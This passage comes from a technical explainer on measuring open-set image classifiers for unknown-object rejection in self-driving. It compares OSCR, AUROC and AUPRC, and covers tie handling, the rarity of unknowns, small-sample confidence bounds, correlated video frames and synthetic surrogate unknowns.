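If a system may accept one unknown character in ten, all four networks look good. If it may accept only one in a hundred, the plain network accepts and correctly labels only 8% of the digits, while Objectosphere does so for 97%. The network with a background class is a fairer comparison for Objectosphere because it also trained on letters. If the system may accept only one unknown in a thousand, Objectosphere still accepts and correctly labels 91% of the digits, compared with 44% for the background-class network.

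These networks are tiny by current standards, and the advantage was less clear in the paper's other experiments. With a larger network trained on ten classes of small photographs and tested with house numbers as the unknowns, the CCR at a false positive rate of 0.0001 was 0.11 for Entropic Open-Set and 0.19 for both Objectosphere and plain softmax. Only a variant that multiplied Objectosphere's softmax values by the strength of the internal response did best at all four rates. The digit experiment still matters for measurement, because its networks differed most at false positive rates of 0.01 and below, which are hard to see on an ordinary graph.

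Researchers therefore often draw the OSCR curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which the step from 0.001 to 0.01 is as wide as the step from 0.1 to 1, so that the strict thresholds are visible. This axis has to start above zero, and the area under the curve on such a graph is not AUOSCR. The left end of the curve also depends on very few objects. In the digit experiment, a rate of 0.0001 corresponds to a single Devanagari character. The size of the test set limits how small a rate can be measured.

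In a larger experiment, the scoring method with the higher AUROC had the lower CCR when few unknowns were accepted. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, trained a network to tell dog breeds apart and tested it with unknowns such as vehicles, devices and food. Scoring by the largest logit gave an AUROC of 0.969, while OpenMax, which compares the network's features with those typical of each class, gave 0.920. But at an unknown acceptance rate of 0.001, OpenMax had a CCR of 28% and the largest logit 14%. At 0.01 the figures were 55% and 50%. The largest logit was ahead only at 0.1, with 66% against 62%.

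Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" using AUROC for open-set classification, partly because of cases like this. The example seems to be mainly a reason not to average over all thresholds. The two closed-set accuracies were nearly equal (68% and 69%), so the reversal probably has little to do with the fact that AUROC ignores classes. A ROC curve with a logarithmic axis would probably have shown the reversal too.

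### Ties and missing thresholds

Softmax values cannot exceed 1, and many round to exactly 1. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, this happens once the top logit is about 20 higher than all the others. Suppose 5% of unknown objects score exactly 1. The strictest threshold that accepts anything is then 1, and it accepts those 5%. The OSCR curve therefore starts at a false positive rate of 5%, and no threshold can produce a rate of 1%.

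Bisgin and colleagues argue that this rules out comparing methods by AUOSCR, because the curves of different methods start at different points. One can still compute an area by drawing a diagonal from the origin to the first point of the curve, which is the same as counting ties as half. But no threshold gives the operating points on that diagonal. If a safety requirement sets the limit at 1%, the system in the example can meet it only by rejecting everything, so its usable CCR is zero. Similarly, when Bisgin and colleagues tune their methods, they add up the CCR at four fixed rates and count zero for any rate that a method cannot reach.

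Ties may also explain some of the zeros in the digit experiment. If more than ten Devanagari characters had a softmax value of exactly 1, any threshold that accepted even one digit would also have accepted more than one character in a thousand. Scores without an upper limit, such as the largest logit, are much less prone to ties.

The exact definition also matters when scores tie. The 2018 formulas count an unknown object if its score is *at or above* the threshold, but a known object only if its score is *above* it. If a known and an unknown object tie, a threshold at their score therefore counts only the unknown one. Bisgin et al. and Rabinowitz et al. use "at or above" for both kinds of object. Depending on the rule, a tied pair can count toward the area as zero, half or one whole pair.

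In the extreme case where a classifier with 75% accuracy gives every object a score of 1, its AUOSCR could be 0, 0.375 or 0.75, depending on the rule for handling ties. If scores rarely tie, the choice of rule makes no practical difference. But as Bisgin and colleagues point out, many publications report "OSCR" as a single number without explaining how they computed it, so readers often cannot tell which rule applies.

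### What one number can hide

Like AUROC, AUOSCR averages over all thresholds, including those nobody would use, and Rabinowitz and colleagues say the two areas share many problems. *OpenAUC* acknowledges this limitation for self-driving, where only low rates of accepting unknowns matter. It suggests using a partial area over those rates, but says this would probably be harder to optimise in training.

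The paper does prove that a high AUOSCR guarantees something about individual thresholds, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose a threshold rejects a share r of the known objects and accepts a share f of the unknown ones. Every accepted unknown object scores higher than every rejected known object, so at least r × f of all pairs are in the wrong order. Those pairs cannot count towards AUOSCR, which gives:

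f ≤ (1 − AUOSCR) / r

With an AUOSCR of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the system could accept up to half of the unknown objects. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit rises to 100%. Replacing AUOSCR with AUROC in the formula gives a limit at least as tight, so also measuring whether known objects are classified correctly does not strengthen the guarantee.

Reading the CCR at a fixed unknown acceptance rate avoids the averaging. Rabinowitz and colleagues propose another single-point metric, F@C95, the lowest unknown acceptance rate at which the CCR is still 95% of the closed-set accuracy. On a large, accurate ImageNet classifier, it ranged from 17% to 53% for GHOST, depending on the unknown images, and from 39% to 64% for the largest softmax value. Even with GHOST, keeping at least 95% of the classifier's accuracy would mean accepting at least one in six unknown objects. Operational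 Open-Set Accuracy goes further by scoring a system at a threshold that its developers chose before the test.

AUOSCR can also improve without any change in how the detector treats unknown objects. If the road detector labeled the cyclist correctly and all twelve scores stayed the same, AUOSCR would rise from 0.563 to 21/32, or 0.656. The detector would classify known objects better, but it would still accept the same unknown objects at every threshold.

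*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell the two kinds of gain apart. It trains classifiers on closely similar classes, such as species of birds or models of aircraft, and adjusts how certain the training labels are for each image. Its main metric is OSCR, reported as a single number and also used to tune the method. It also reports AUROC and closed-set accuracy. If the OSCR figure is the area under the curve, dividing it by the accuracy gives the AUROC among correctly classified images.

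| Aircraft classifier, PostMax score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | 81.2% | 83.0% |
| OSCR, easy unknowns | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| AUROC, easy unknowns | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| OSCR divided by accuracy, easy unknowns | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| OSCR, hard unknowns | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| AUROC, hard unknowns | 72.6% | 75.1% |
| OSCR divided by accuracy, hard unknowns | 79.4% | 81.3% |

With the easy unknowns, which look less like the known aircraft, the whole gain in OSCR came from better classification, and the ranking got slightly worse. With the hard unknowns, both improved, and OSCR rose by 3.0 percentage points. This is the largest gain in the paper, which reports it as a relative change of 4.7%. The changes for the easy unknowns are too small to prove anything about the method, because each figure is an average of three training runs, and the runs differed from one another by more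 than these changes. But they show why a paper that reports AUOSCR should also report accuracy and AUROC, as Bahavan and colleagues do. Without those figures, readers could not tell where each gain came from.

### Different mistakes, same CCR

The CCR treats wrong labels and false alarms alike. Suppose that, at the same unknown acceptance rate, one system labels 10% of pedestrians as cars and another flags 10% of pedestrians as unknown. If they handle everything else correctly, both have the same CCR, even though the first reports a car to the planner where a person is walking and the second at least avoids reporting a false class.

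AUROC distinguishes the two kinds of mistake, but it can be lower for the safer one. Suppose the score of the misclassified cyclist in the road example drops from 0.90 to 0.10. At a threshold of 0.50, the system now rejects the cyclist instead of calling it a pedestrian, which is arguably safer. AUROC falls from 0.719 to 20/32, or 0.625, because the cyclist no longer scores higher than any unknown object. AUOSCR stays at 0.563 because the misclassified cyclist doesn't count towards it at any score.

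CCR also doesn't show which classes the system confuses. Calling a pedestrian a car removes one object from the number classified correctly, just as calling a bus a truck does. Plotting the ROC and OSCR curves together separates false alarms from wrong labels, but a developer also needs a table of which classes the system mistook for which.

### Classes that lose the most

An overall CCR can also hide large differences between classes. If the network is less confident about one class than about the others, objects in that class tend to have lower scores, so a threshold strict enough to reject unknown objects will reject more objects from that class than from the others. To measure this effect, Rabinowitz and colleagues applied one threshold to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, computed each class's CCR, and divided the standard deviation of the 1,000 values by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient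 of variation, is 0 if every class has the same CCR and grows as the CCRs differ more relative to their mean.

The table compares GHOST to the largest softmax value on two networks. The unknown images come from additional ImageNet classes, and the coefficients apply when 10% of those images are accepted.

| Network and unknowns | AUOSCR, GHOST | AUOSCR, softmax | Coefficient of variation, GHOST | Coefficient of variation, softmax |
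|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-H, easy | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| MAE-H, hard | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| DenseNet-121, easy | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet-121, hard | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

On DenseNet-121, the softmax value has a slightly higher AUOSCR than GHOST, but its losses are spread much less evenly across classes. Someone comparing only the areas would choose the softmax value and miss this difference. Some of the variation is chance, because each class has only 50 test images. If a typical class had a CCR of 60% or 70%, chance alone would produce a coefficient of variation of roughly 0.1, which is well below every value in the table.

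Rabinowitz and colleagues also compared the 10% of classes with the highest closed-set accuracy to the 10% with the lowest. As they tightened the threshold on the softmax value, CCR fell much faster for the worst classes than for the best. With GHOST, CCR fell by about the same amount in both groups. GHOST is their own method, so its advantage needs independent confirmation, but CCR fell unequally with every other score they tested.

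They use ImageNet as a stand-in for real applications and note that fairness between its classes is not a serious concern in itself. The problem could be worse on a road. Every ImageNet class has the same number of test images, so each class counts equally in the overall CCR, but a road test may contain far more cars than pedestrians. If a system correctly accepts 95% of 900 cars and 45% of 100 pedestrians, its overall CCR is 90%. Raising the CCR for cars by three points would increase the overall figure as much as raising the CCR for pedestrians by 27. To find out how a threshold affects pedestrians, a developer therefore has to compute their CCR separately, at the same unknown acceptance rate as for the other classes.

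## What happens when unknown objects are rare?

Adding a hundred copies of every known object to a test set changes neither AUROC nor AUOSCR, so neither metric reflects how rare unknown objects are. But if nearly everything a car meets on the road belongs to a known class, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. A test set with few unknown objects also gives an imprecise estimate of how well a system rejects them, however many known objects it contains.

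### Why prevalence drops out

Prevalence affects alarm precision, the share of rejected objects that are unknown, but not the ROC and OSCR curves, because each rate on those curves is a share of only the known objects or only the unknown ones. In the twelve-object example, a threshold of 0.50 rejects the ladder, the cardboard box and one pedestrian. Two of these three objects are unknown, so the precision is 67%. But a third of all the objects in that example are unknown, a much larger share than would be usual on a road.

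To find the precision at another prevalence π, count both kinds of alarm. A share π of all objects is unknown, and the system rejects a share R of those (the unknown rejection rate). The other 1 − π are known, and the system rejects a share F of those (the false-alarm rate). Therefore:

alarm precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

This is Bayes' rule. In the example, R is 50% and F is 12.5%. If only one object per 1,000 is unknown, precision falls from 67% to 0.4%, so about one alarm in 250 is real. The detector, the threshold and the AUROC of 0.719 do not change.

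The formula is easier to use as a ratio:

real alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × [R / F]

The first factor depends on where the car drives, and the second on the system and its threshold. With one unknown per 1,000 objects, the first factor is 1/999, so R must be 999 times as large as F for half of the alarms to be real. Because R cannot exceed 100%, any system with a false-alarm rate above about 0.1% will raise mostly false alarms, even if it catches every unknown object.

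### An AUROC of 0.95 on a road with few unknowns

The table uses the two-normal model with equal spreads to show how the rarity of unknown objects affects a system with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.95. It assumes one million objects, of which 1,000 are unknown.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Unknown objects rejected | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 752 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
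| 0.1% | 999 | 222 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 82 | 45% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the system catches three quarters of the unknown objects, but only about one alarm in 67 is real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% raises precision to 45%, but the system then misses 92% of the unknown objects. No threshold in the table gives both tolerable precision and a tolerable number of misses.

Rejection can help even when its precision is low. Without it, one in 1,000 of the objects that the planner receives as known would really be unknown. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that falls to about one in 3,800, but 49,950 known objects lose their class label.

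AUROC does not determine how bad the trade-off is. The three model systems described earlier all have an AUROC of 0.95, and the one whose unknown scores are twice as spread out did worst when the unknown acceptance rate had to be 1%. It does best when the false-alarm rate has to be 0.01% instead, catching 49% of the unknown objects, and 83% of its alarms are real. The system whose *known* scores are twice as spread out catches fewer than one unknown object in 10,000, and fewer than one in 1,000 of its alarms are real. When unknown scores are widely spread, some unknown objects score above most known ones and are hard to catch, but many others score so far below them that the system can reject them with almost no false alarms. The best of the three systems therefore depends on which error the developer has to keep near zero.

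Work in other fields has found the effect to be as large in practice as the formula implies. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applied one detector to three pools of data named after US economic announcements. In two pools, 100% and 82% of the items were real cases, and the detector's average precision was 0.955. In the third pool, only 10.5% were real, and the precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that Bayes' rule predicted. That prediction used the third pool's own prevalence and detection rate, which a team would not normally know before deployment, so the close match confirms the arithmetic more than it shows that anyone could have forecast the result.

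Prevalence can also change which system looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of detectors. If 1% of images are AI-generated, the single detector's precision is 57% and the ensemble's is 13%, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. The paper notes that this reverses the practical conclusion from its main results.

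### Finding the prevalence

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and a developer would need to replace it with a rate measured on the relevant roads. Research datasets are a poor source for this rate because a dataset built to study unknown objects probably contains more of them than ordinary driving does. In DriveOSS, for example, 33 of the 52 scenes contain unknown objects.

One way to measure the rate is to label a random sample of everything the car meets, but the sample must be large when unknowns are rare. If a sample of 10,000 objects contains ten unknown ones, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For the system in the table, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm precision could be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.7%. This range shows that most alarms would be false, but it is too wide to give a precise number of false alarms for each real one.

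The rate of unknown objects also varies from place to place. If one object in 50 is unknown near a building site and one in 10,000 on a motorway, the same system at the same threshold has an alarm precision of 23% near the building site and 0.15% on the motorway. A figure for alarm precision is therefore meaningless without the prevalence of unknown objects.

### The precision-recall curve

When positives are rare, many researchers replace the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve. If unknown objects are the positive class, recall is the unknown rejection rate and precision is the alarm precision. The area under the curve is called AUPRC or AUPR, and is usually computed by averaging the precision over the positive objects.

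In the twelve-object example, as the threshold rises from a value that rejects nothing, the system first rejects the cardboard box, at a precision of 1/1. By the time it rejects the ladder, it has also rejected a pedestrian, so the precision is 2/3. The precision is 3/5 at the mobile bin and 4/10 at the shopping cart. The average of these four precisions is 0.667. A random ranking of many objects would give an area equal to the prevalence, here 0.333.

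Replacing every known object with a hundred copies of itself changes the four precisions to 1/1, 2/102, 3/203 and 4/604 and lowers their average to 0.26, while AUROC stays at 0.719. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows the same contrast with a larger sample. With 100 positive cases and a fixed distribution of scores, raising the number of negatives from 100 to 1,900 lowers average precision from 0.918 to 0.463 and precision at the chosen threshold from 94.4% to 47.2%.

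AUPRC also depends on which class is positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain that papers on out-of-distribution detection often distinguish "AUPR-in", with known images as positives, from "AUPR-out", with unknown ones. With the hundred copies, AUPR-out is 0.26 and AUPR-in is 0.998, but a random ranking would already get an AUPR-in of 0.995, because 800 of the 804 objects are known. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) uses the version with known samples as positives, and describes AUPRC as particularly useful for imbalanced data. That description doesn't fit a test in which unknown objects are the rare class, because AUPR-in is then close to 1 for almost any system.

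### The case for precision-recall

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for the precision-recall curve in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. In their 20-item example, a classifier finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. With ten positives and ten negatives, its precision is 0.6. With five positives and 15 negatives, only three of its nine alarms are real, so its precision falls to 0.33. Its accuracy stays at 0.6, and the two rates on the ROC plot don't change either. They argue that readers see a good-looking ROC curve and wrongly conclude that the classifier's alarms will be reliable.

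They argue that the test data for the final evaluation of a finished model should ideally have the same mix of classes as the population where the model will work, but they acknowledge that this mix is usually unknown. This is a serious limitation for unknown-object rejection, because the number of unknown objects in a benchmark is whatever its designers collected, and precision on the benchmark depends as much on that choice as on the detector.

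Two replies appeared in 2024. In one, *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 items, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's median AUROC stayed constant across these ratios, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. They conclude that imbalance does not inflate AUROC, contrary to what many papers claim. At one point on the ROC curve, a classifier had a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They argue that the ROC curve does not obscure this difference, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the precision from that point.

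The reverse calculation doesn't work for areas. Richardson and colleagues tried three corrections to AUPRC: subtracting the random baseline, dividing by the baseline, and rescaling the area between the baseline and 1. None removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. AUPRC figures from test sets with different proportions of unknown objects are therefore not comparable, even after these corrections.

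### Which mistakes count most

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, take a different route. They show exactly how the two areas weigh a system's errors. With unknown objects as positives, their first theorem becomes:

AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (F / alarm rate)

The averages use one threshold per unknown object, set just above that object's score. F is the false-alarm rate at each threshold, and the alarm rate is the share of *all* objects that the system rejects there. For the twelve objects, F is 0, 1/8, 2/8 and 6/8, which gives an AUROC of 0.719. The alarm rates are 1/12, 3/12, 5/12 and 10/12, which gives an AUPRC of 0.667, the same as before.

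Dividing by the alarm rate makes false alarms count for more at thresholds where the system raises few alarms. McDermott and colleagues illustrate this with the smallest possible improvement, swapping the scores of two neighbouring objects that are in the wrong order. Three such swaps are possible in the example.

| Swap | AUROC after the swap | AUPRC after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder and pedestrian (0.45 and 0.40) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
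| Mobile bin and bus (0.60 and 0.55) | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Shopping cart and cyclist (0.92 and 0.90) | 0.750 | 0.678 |

AUROC rises by the same amount each time. AUPRC rises most for the ladder, which the detector already scored as unfamiliar, and least for the shopping cart, which it classified as a cyclist with near certainty. A developer who selects models by AUPRC would therefore tend to improve rejection of objects that are already easy to reject.

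McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how serious each type of error is, and also when missing a positive is worse than a false alarm, as in early cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are worse and fairness between groups is not a concern, for example when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

The paper's reasoning about screening would seem to favour AUROC for road detection, since missing an unknown object is dangerous, but it assumes that the system will run at a threshold that raises many alarms. With one unknown per 1,000 objects, a car may not be able to run there. If its false-alarm rate has to stay below 0.1%, it will accept the shopping cart whichever metric the developers used, and the improvements that matter are among the objects with the lowest scores. Full AUROC mostly measures performance at thresholds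 that the car cannot use. AUPRC emphasises the low-score region, but in a way that depends on the arbitrary mix of objects in the test.

Partial area, described earlier, can help when unknown objects are rare. In a simulation by Richardson and colleagues, the full area did not distinguish two classifiers whose ROC curves crossed. The partial area up to a false-positive rate of 10% did, and it stayed the same at every prevalence. On the ROC plot used here, with known objects as positives, this region is the strip along the top where the system keeps at least 90% of known objects. For a road with one unknown per 1,000 objects, a 10% limit is far too loose. The limit would have to be 0.1% or lower for real alarms to have any chance of outnumbering false ones.

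AUPRC can also favour groups in which positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues prove that, if positives are rare enough in one group and the scores in that group are perfectly calibrated, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, selecting by AUPRC improved the ranking in the first group but made it worse in the second under the more realistic of two procedures. The effect was milder on four real datasets, and the results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence. By the same logic, a developer who tuned a road detector by AUPRC could improve it near building sites and neglect motorways, where unknown objects are rarer but cars travel faster.

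### How the advice stands now

The belief that AUPRC is better than AUROC for imbalanced data is widespread but poorly supported. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that state it, of which 167 cite no source for it and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. Richardson and colleagues trace the belief to an aside in a much-cited 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can look overly optimistic when classes are very unequal in size.

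Sources still disagree about whether AUROC is a suitable metric when classes are imbalanced. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the warning that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance, since a large number of false positives may still be a small share of the negatives. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls AUPRC far more informative than AUROC at low prevalence. *OOD-RL-Bench* instead uses AUROC as its main metric and AUPRC as a secondary one. It also matches normal and anomalous moments in its test so that an uninformative detector has an AUPRC of about 0.5. Without matching, anomalies would fill two thirds of the recording and raise this baseline to about 0.67.

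Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of how often an alarm will be real with the question of which of two detectors separates unknown objects better. Comparing detectors requires a metric that doesn't depend on the composition of the test set. Knowing how often an alarm will be real requires the precision, and Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a ROC curve alone doesn't give it. A precision-recall area isn't much help either, because a deployed system runs at one threshold. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* makes this point about medical tests and recommends never reporting an area without the sensitivity and precision at the operating point that the device will use.

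AUROC's independence from prevalence is therefore useful when the prevalence in use is unknown, when it varies from road to road, or when researchers want to compare results from test sets with different proportions of unknown objects. OSCR has the same advantage. Suppose researchers instead of OSCR used the share of all objects that the system handles correctly. At one unknown per 1,000 objects, the twelve-object detector would score 62.5% with its threshold and 74.9% with no rejection, so the best policy under that measure would be never to reject anything.

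Calculating the precision for a new prevalence assumes that the scores within each group stay the same. Near a building site, unknown objects are more common and also different, so a developer would have to measure the rejection rate there again.

### Few unknown objects in the test

Suppose a test set has 10,000 known objects and 20 unknown ones, and the AUROC is 0.95. The standard error formula given earlier also needs the probabilities Q₁ and Q₂. For planning a test before any data exist, Hanley and McNeil provide shortcuts based on exponential distributions. With unknown objects in the role of their abnormal scans, these are:

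Q₁ = 2A² / (1 + A) = 0.926

Q₂ = A / (2 − A) = 0.905

The standard error is 0.034, nearly all of it due to the 20 unknown objects. It would rise only to 0.035 with 100 known objects instead of 10,000, but would fall to 0.0034 with 2,000 unknown objects instead of 20. AUROC is an average of strip heights, one per unknown object, so adding known objects makes each height more exact but still leaves only 20 to average. Replacing an easy cardboard box with another shopping cart that scores above every known object would lower the AUROC by 0.05.

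With 20 unknown objects against 10,000 known ones, the standard error depends heavily on the shortcut used for Q₁ and Q₂, although Hanley and McNeil found that the type of distribution made little difference. Swapping which group is treated as the abnormal scans, which has no effect when the groups are the same size, changes the standard error from 0.034 to 0.011. The two-normal model with equal spreads gives about 0.022. Once the test has been run, it is better to estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the actual scores, although 20 unknown objects provide only a rough estimate.

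The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, would run from 0.88 to 1.02, but AUROC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that estimates close to 1 have a lopsided distribution, with a longer tail towards 0.5, so a symmetric interval is wrong. In *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) simulated tests with ten cases in each group and computed DeLong's interval, a popular method that should contain the true AUROC 95% of the time. It did so 90% of the time when the true AUROC was 0.76, but only 79% of the time when it was 0.92. With 100 cases per group, it did so 94% of the time at both values. Their own new intervals did worse than DeLong's in the smallest samples. They did not test groups as unequal as 20 and 10,000, but the small group would probably cause the same problem.

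Comparing two good systems takes many unknown objects. According to Hanley and McNeil's sample-size table, a test needs 457 known and 457 unknown objects per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.975. This assumes that each system is tested on a separate set of objects. Testing both on the same objects requires fewer, because differences in difficulty between objects then affect both systems alike.

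### When the test finds no misses

A developer might hope to avoid these complications by reporting that the system accepted none of the unknown test objects. This result is weaker than it sounds. If the true unknown acceptance rate is p, the chance of no misses among n independent unknown objects is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

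With 20 unknown objects and no misses, the exact upper bound on the miss rate is 14%. A system that mistakes one in eight unknown objects for a known class would pass this test about 7% of the time. With 300 objects and no misses, the bound is 1%, and with 4,500 it is 0.067%, or one in 1,500. A single miss among the 4,500 would raise it to about one in 950.

The number of unknown objects in a test set also limits which acceptance rates can be measured. With 4,500 unknown objects, the smallest measurable rate above zero is 1/4,500 (0.022%). If a paper reports the CCR at an unknown acceptance rate of 0.01% on such a set, the threshold accepts none of the unknown test objects. That CCR depends on the score of the single most familiar-looking unknown object, and the true acceptance rate at that threshold could still be as high as one in 1,500.

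Known objects are easier to collect, but measuring a very low false-alarm rate requires a great many of them. The 45% precision in the earlier table depended on a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. If developers estimate that rate from a test in which the system rejects one of 10,000 known objects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0003% to 0.056%. Even if they knew exactly that the system catches 8% of unknown objects, the alarm precision could be from 13% to 97%.

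*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes the broader criticism that test sets cannot provide error estimates with narrow confidence intervals. Makers of self-driving cars need such estimates because a car on a highway cannot pause its perception system when it sees something unfamiliar. The criticism is too strong for moderate error rates. A test on 300 independent unknown objects without a miss supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, provided that the objects are a random sample of what the car will meet. Such a sample is hard to obtain, though, and a rate like one in 100,000 would require 300,000 objects, which is probably out of reach.

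### Why frames are not independent samples

Extra video frames of an unknown object give information about how the detector handles that object, but very little about how it handles unknown objects in general. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 300 images of a shopping cart in ten seconds, and 15 such objects are enough to fill a test set of 4,500 images. But consecutive frames show the same cart in the same light from almost the same angle. If the detector mistakes the cart for a cyclist in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

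The formula for the variance of an average shows how much the repetition costs. Suppose each object appears in m frames and the results for any two frames of the same object have a correlation of ρ. Then N frames are worth only about this many independent ones:

effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between frames of one object | Effective sample size of 4,500 frames |
|---|---|
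| 0 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 146 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 |

A correlation of only 0.1 between frames of the same object reduces the effective sample size by 97%. If the frames of each object always agree, the 15 objects provide only 15 independent samples. A test with no misses then gives an upper bound of 18% on the miss rate, whereas treating every frame as independent would give 0.067%.

Counting frames also changes what the metric measures, because it weights each object by how long it stays in view. A cart that stands beside a queue of traffic for ten seconds contributes 300 frames, while a ladder that the car passes in half a second contributes 15. The cart has 20 times the ladder's weight in AUROC or the unknown acceptance rate. This weighting has no safety justification, and it gives the least weight to the object with the shortest warning time.

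The remedy is to treat the object as the unit of analysis. Developers can compute one result per object or give each object the same total weight. For a confidence interval, they can use a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole objects at random, with all their frames, and recomputes the metric each time. Ordinary confidence intervals computed on frames will be too narrow, whatever the formula.

Objects in the same scene can also be related. Five boxes that fell off the same lorry look alike and lie in the same light, so the scene may be a better sampling unit than the object. Counted by scene, DriveOSS has 33 samples with unknown objects. If a system accepted none of the unknown objects in those scenes, the 95% upper bound on the share of such scenes in which it would accept at least one would still be 8.7%.

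To support a claim that the unknown acceptance rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test about 3,000 independent unknown objects without the detector accepting any. If one object in 1,000 is unknown, finding that many in ordinary traffic means checking about three million separate objects, which gives developers a strong reason to test with surrogate unknowns instead.

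## Do synthetic and substitute unknowns predict performance on real ones?

Researchers can collect or make surrogate unknowns in bulk. Testing with them is useful if the system rejects them because they fit none of the known classes, which is also why it would reject real unknowns. But surrogates often differ from known objects in other ways. If a dog pasted into a street scene has a sharp cut-out edge, a system could reject it because of the edge and still accept a real dog as a known object.

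### Five kinds of surrogate

The simplest surrogates for real unknowns are classes held out from the same dataset as the known ones. In *LORD*, Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups. They treated 12 groups as known, trained with four others as unknowns and kept the last four for testing. Because all the pictures come from one collection, differences in camera or resolution can't give the unknowns away. However, the network that extracted the features had already been trained on ImageNet, which, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, covers all the CIFAR-100 classes. They argue that the test is still open-set because the two datasets differ in resolution, networks forget during retraining, and the final classifier is never trained on ImageNet. This is plausible, but a network that once learned to recognise lamps may still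 distinguish them from the known classes more easily than it would a truly new kind of object.

AUROC also depends on which classes are held out. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, sorted unknown classes into easy and hard groups by how much they have in common with the known classes. For the aircraft classifier described earlier, the hard unknowns lowered AUROC by about nine percentage points.

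Researchers can also use a whole second dataset as the unknowns. This takes almost no work, but the two datasets usually differ in resolution, framing, compression and camera. For example, a system could separate house numbers from animals by blur or colour rather than by class.

A third option is to cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another. The cut can leave a hard edge, and the object may be sharper than its surroundings, lit from the wrong side or missing a shadow. It may also be somewhere impossible, as when a sofa appears in the sky. A variant is to render the whole scene by computer. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) describes StreetHazards as using a game engine and a driving simulator to produce 1,500 test images, with 250 models of unusual objects. Rendering lights the object and the street consistently, but neither looks quite like a photograph.

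A fourth option is to add unknown objects with a generative model. An engineer masks part of a street photograph and prompts the model to fill it with, say, a wardrobe lying on the road. The model can add a matching shadow and soft edges, but it may leave its own noise pattern or an unusually smooth texture. It may also produce a typical wardrobe every time, or something that isn't a wardrobe at all, so a person has to check the results.

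The fifth kind of surrogate has no image. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it assigns a class, and researchers can make up new lists directly. Koch and colleagues use mixup, which blends the features of two known objects from different classes:

new features = λ × features of object 1 + (1 − λ) × features of object 2

Here λ is between 0 and 1. The blend may land on a third known class, which Koch and colleagues call the occupation problem. For example, if cyclists have the value 0 on some feature, motorcycles 5 and cars 10, the midpoint between a cyclist and a car is a motorcycle. They filter out such cases. They also describe an alternative that fits a normal distribution to each known class and samples points near its boundary, but they consider the normality assumption too simple.

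Feature-space outliers have no edges or shadows to distinguish them from real objects, but their length can. The midpoint between two feature vectors of length 1 at right angles has a length of about 0.71. A score based on feature length, like the one Dhamija and colleagues combine with softmax, could therefore reject many blended outliers just because their vectors are short. These outliers also bypass the part of the network that turns an image into features, so they cannot show whether that part responds sensibly to a real unknown object such as a ladder.

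### Known objects as a control

Researchers can insert *known* objects by the same procedure to test whether a system responds to the object or to the way it was inserted. If the system accepts pedestrians in untouched photographs but rejects pasted ones, the pasting lowers the score.

To apply the result with the two-normal model, suppose all scores have a standard deviation of 1, real unknown objects score 1 point lower than known ones on average, and pasting lowers any object's score by 1.5 points.

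| Comparison | Gap between mean scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched known and pasted unknown | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| Pasted known and pasted unknown | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Untouched known and pasted known | 1.5 | 0.86 |

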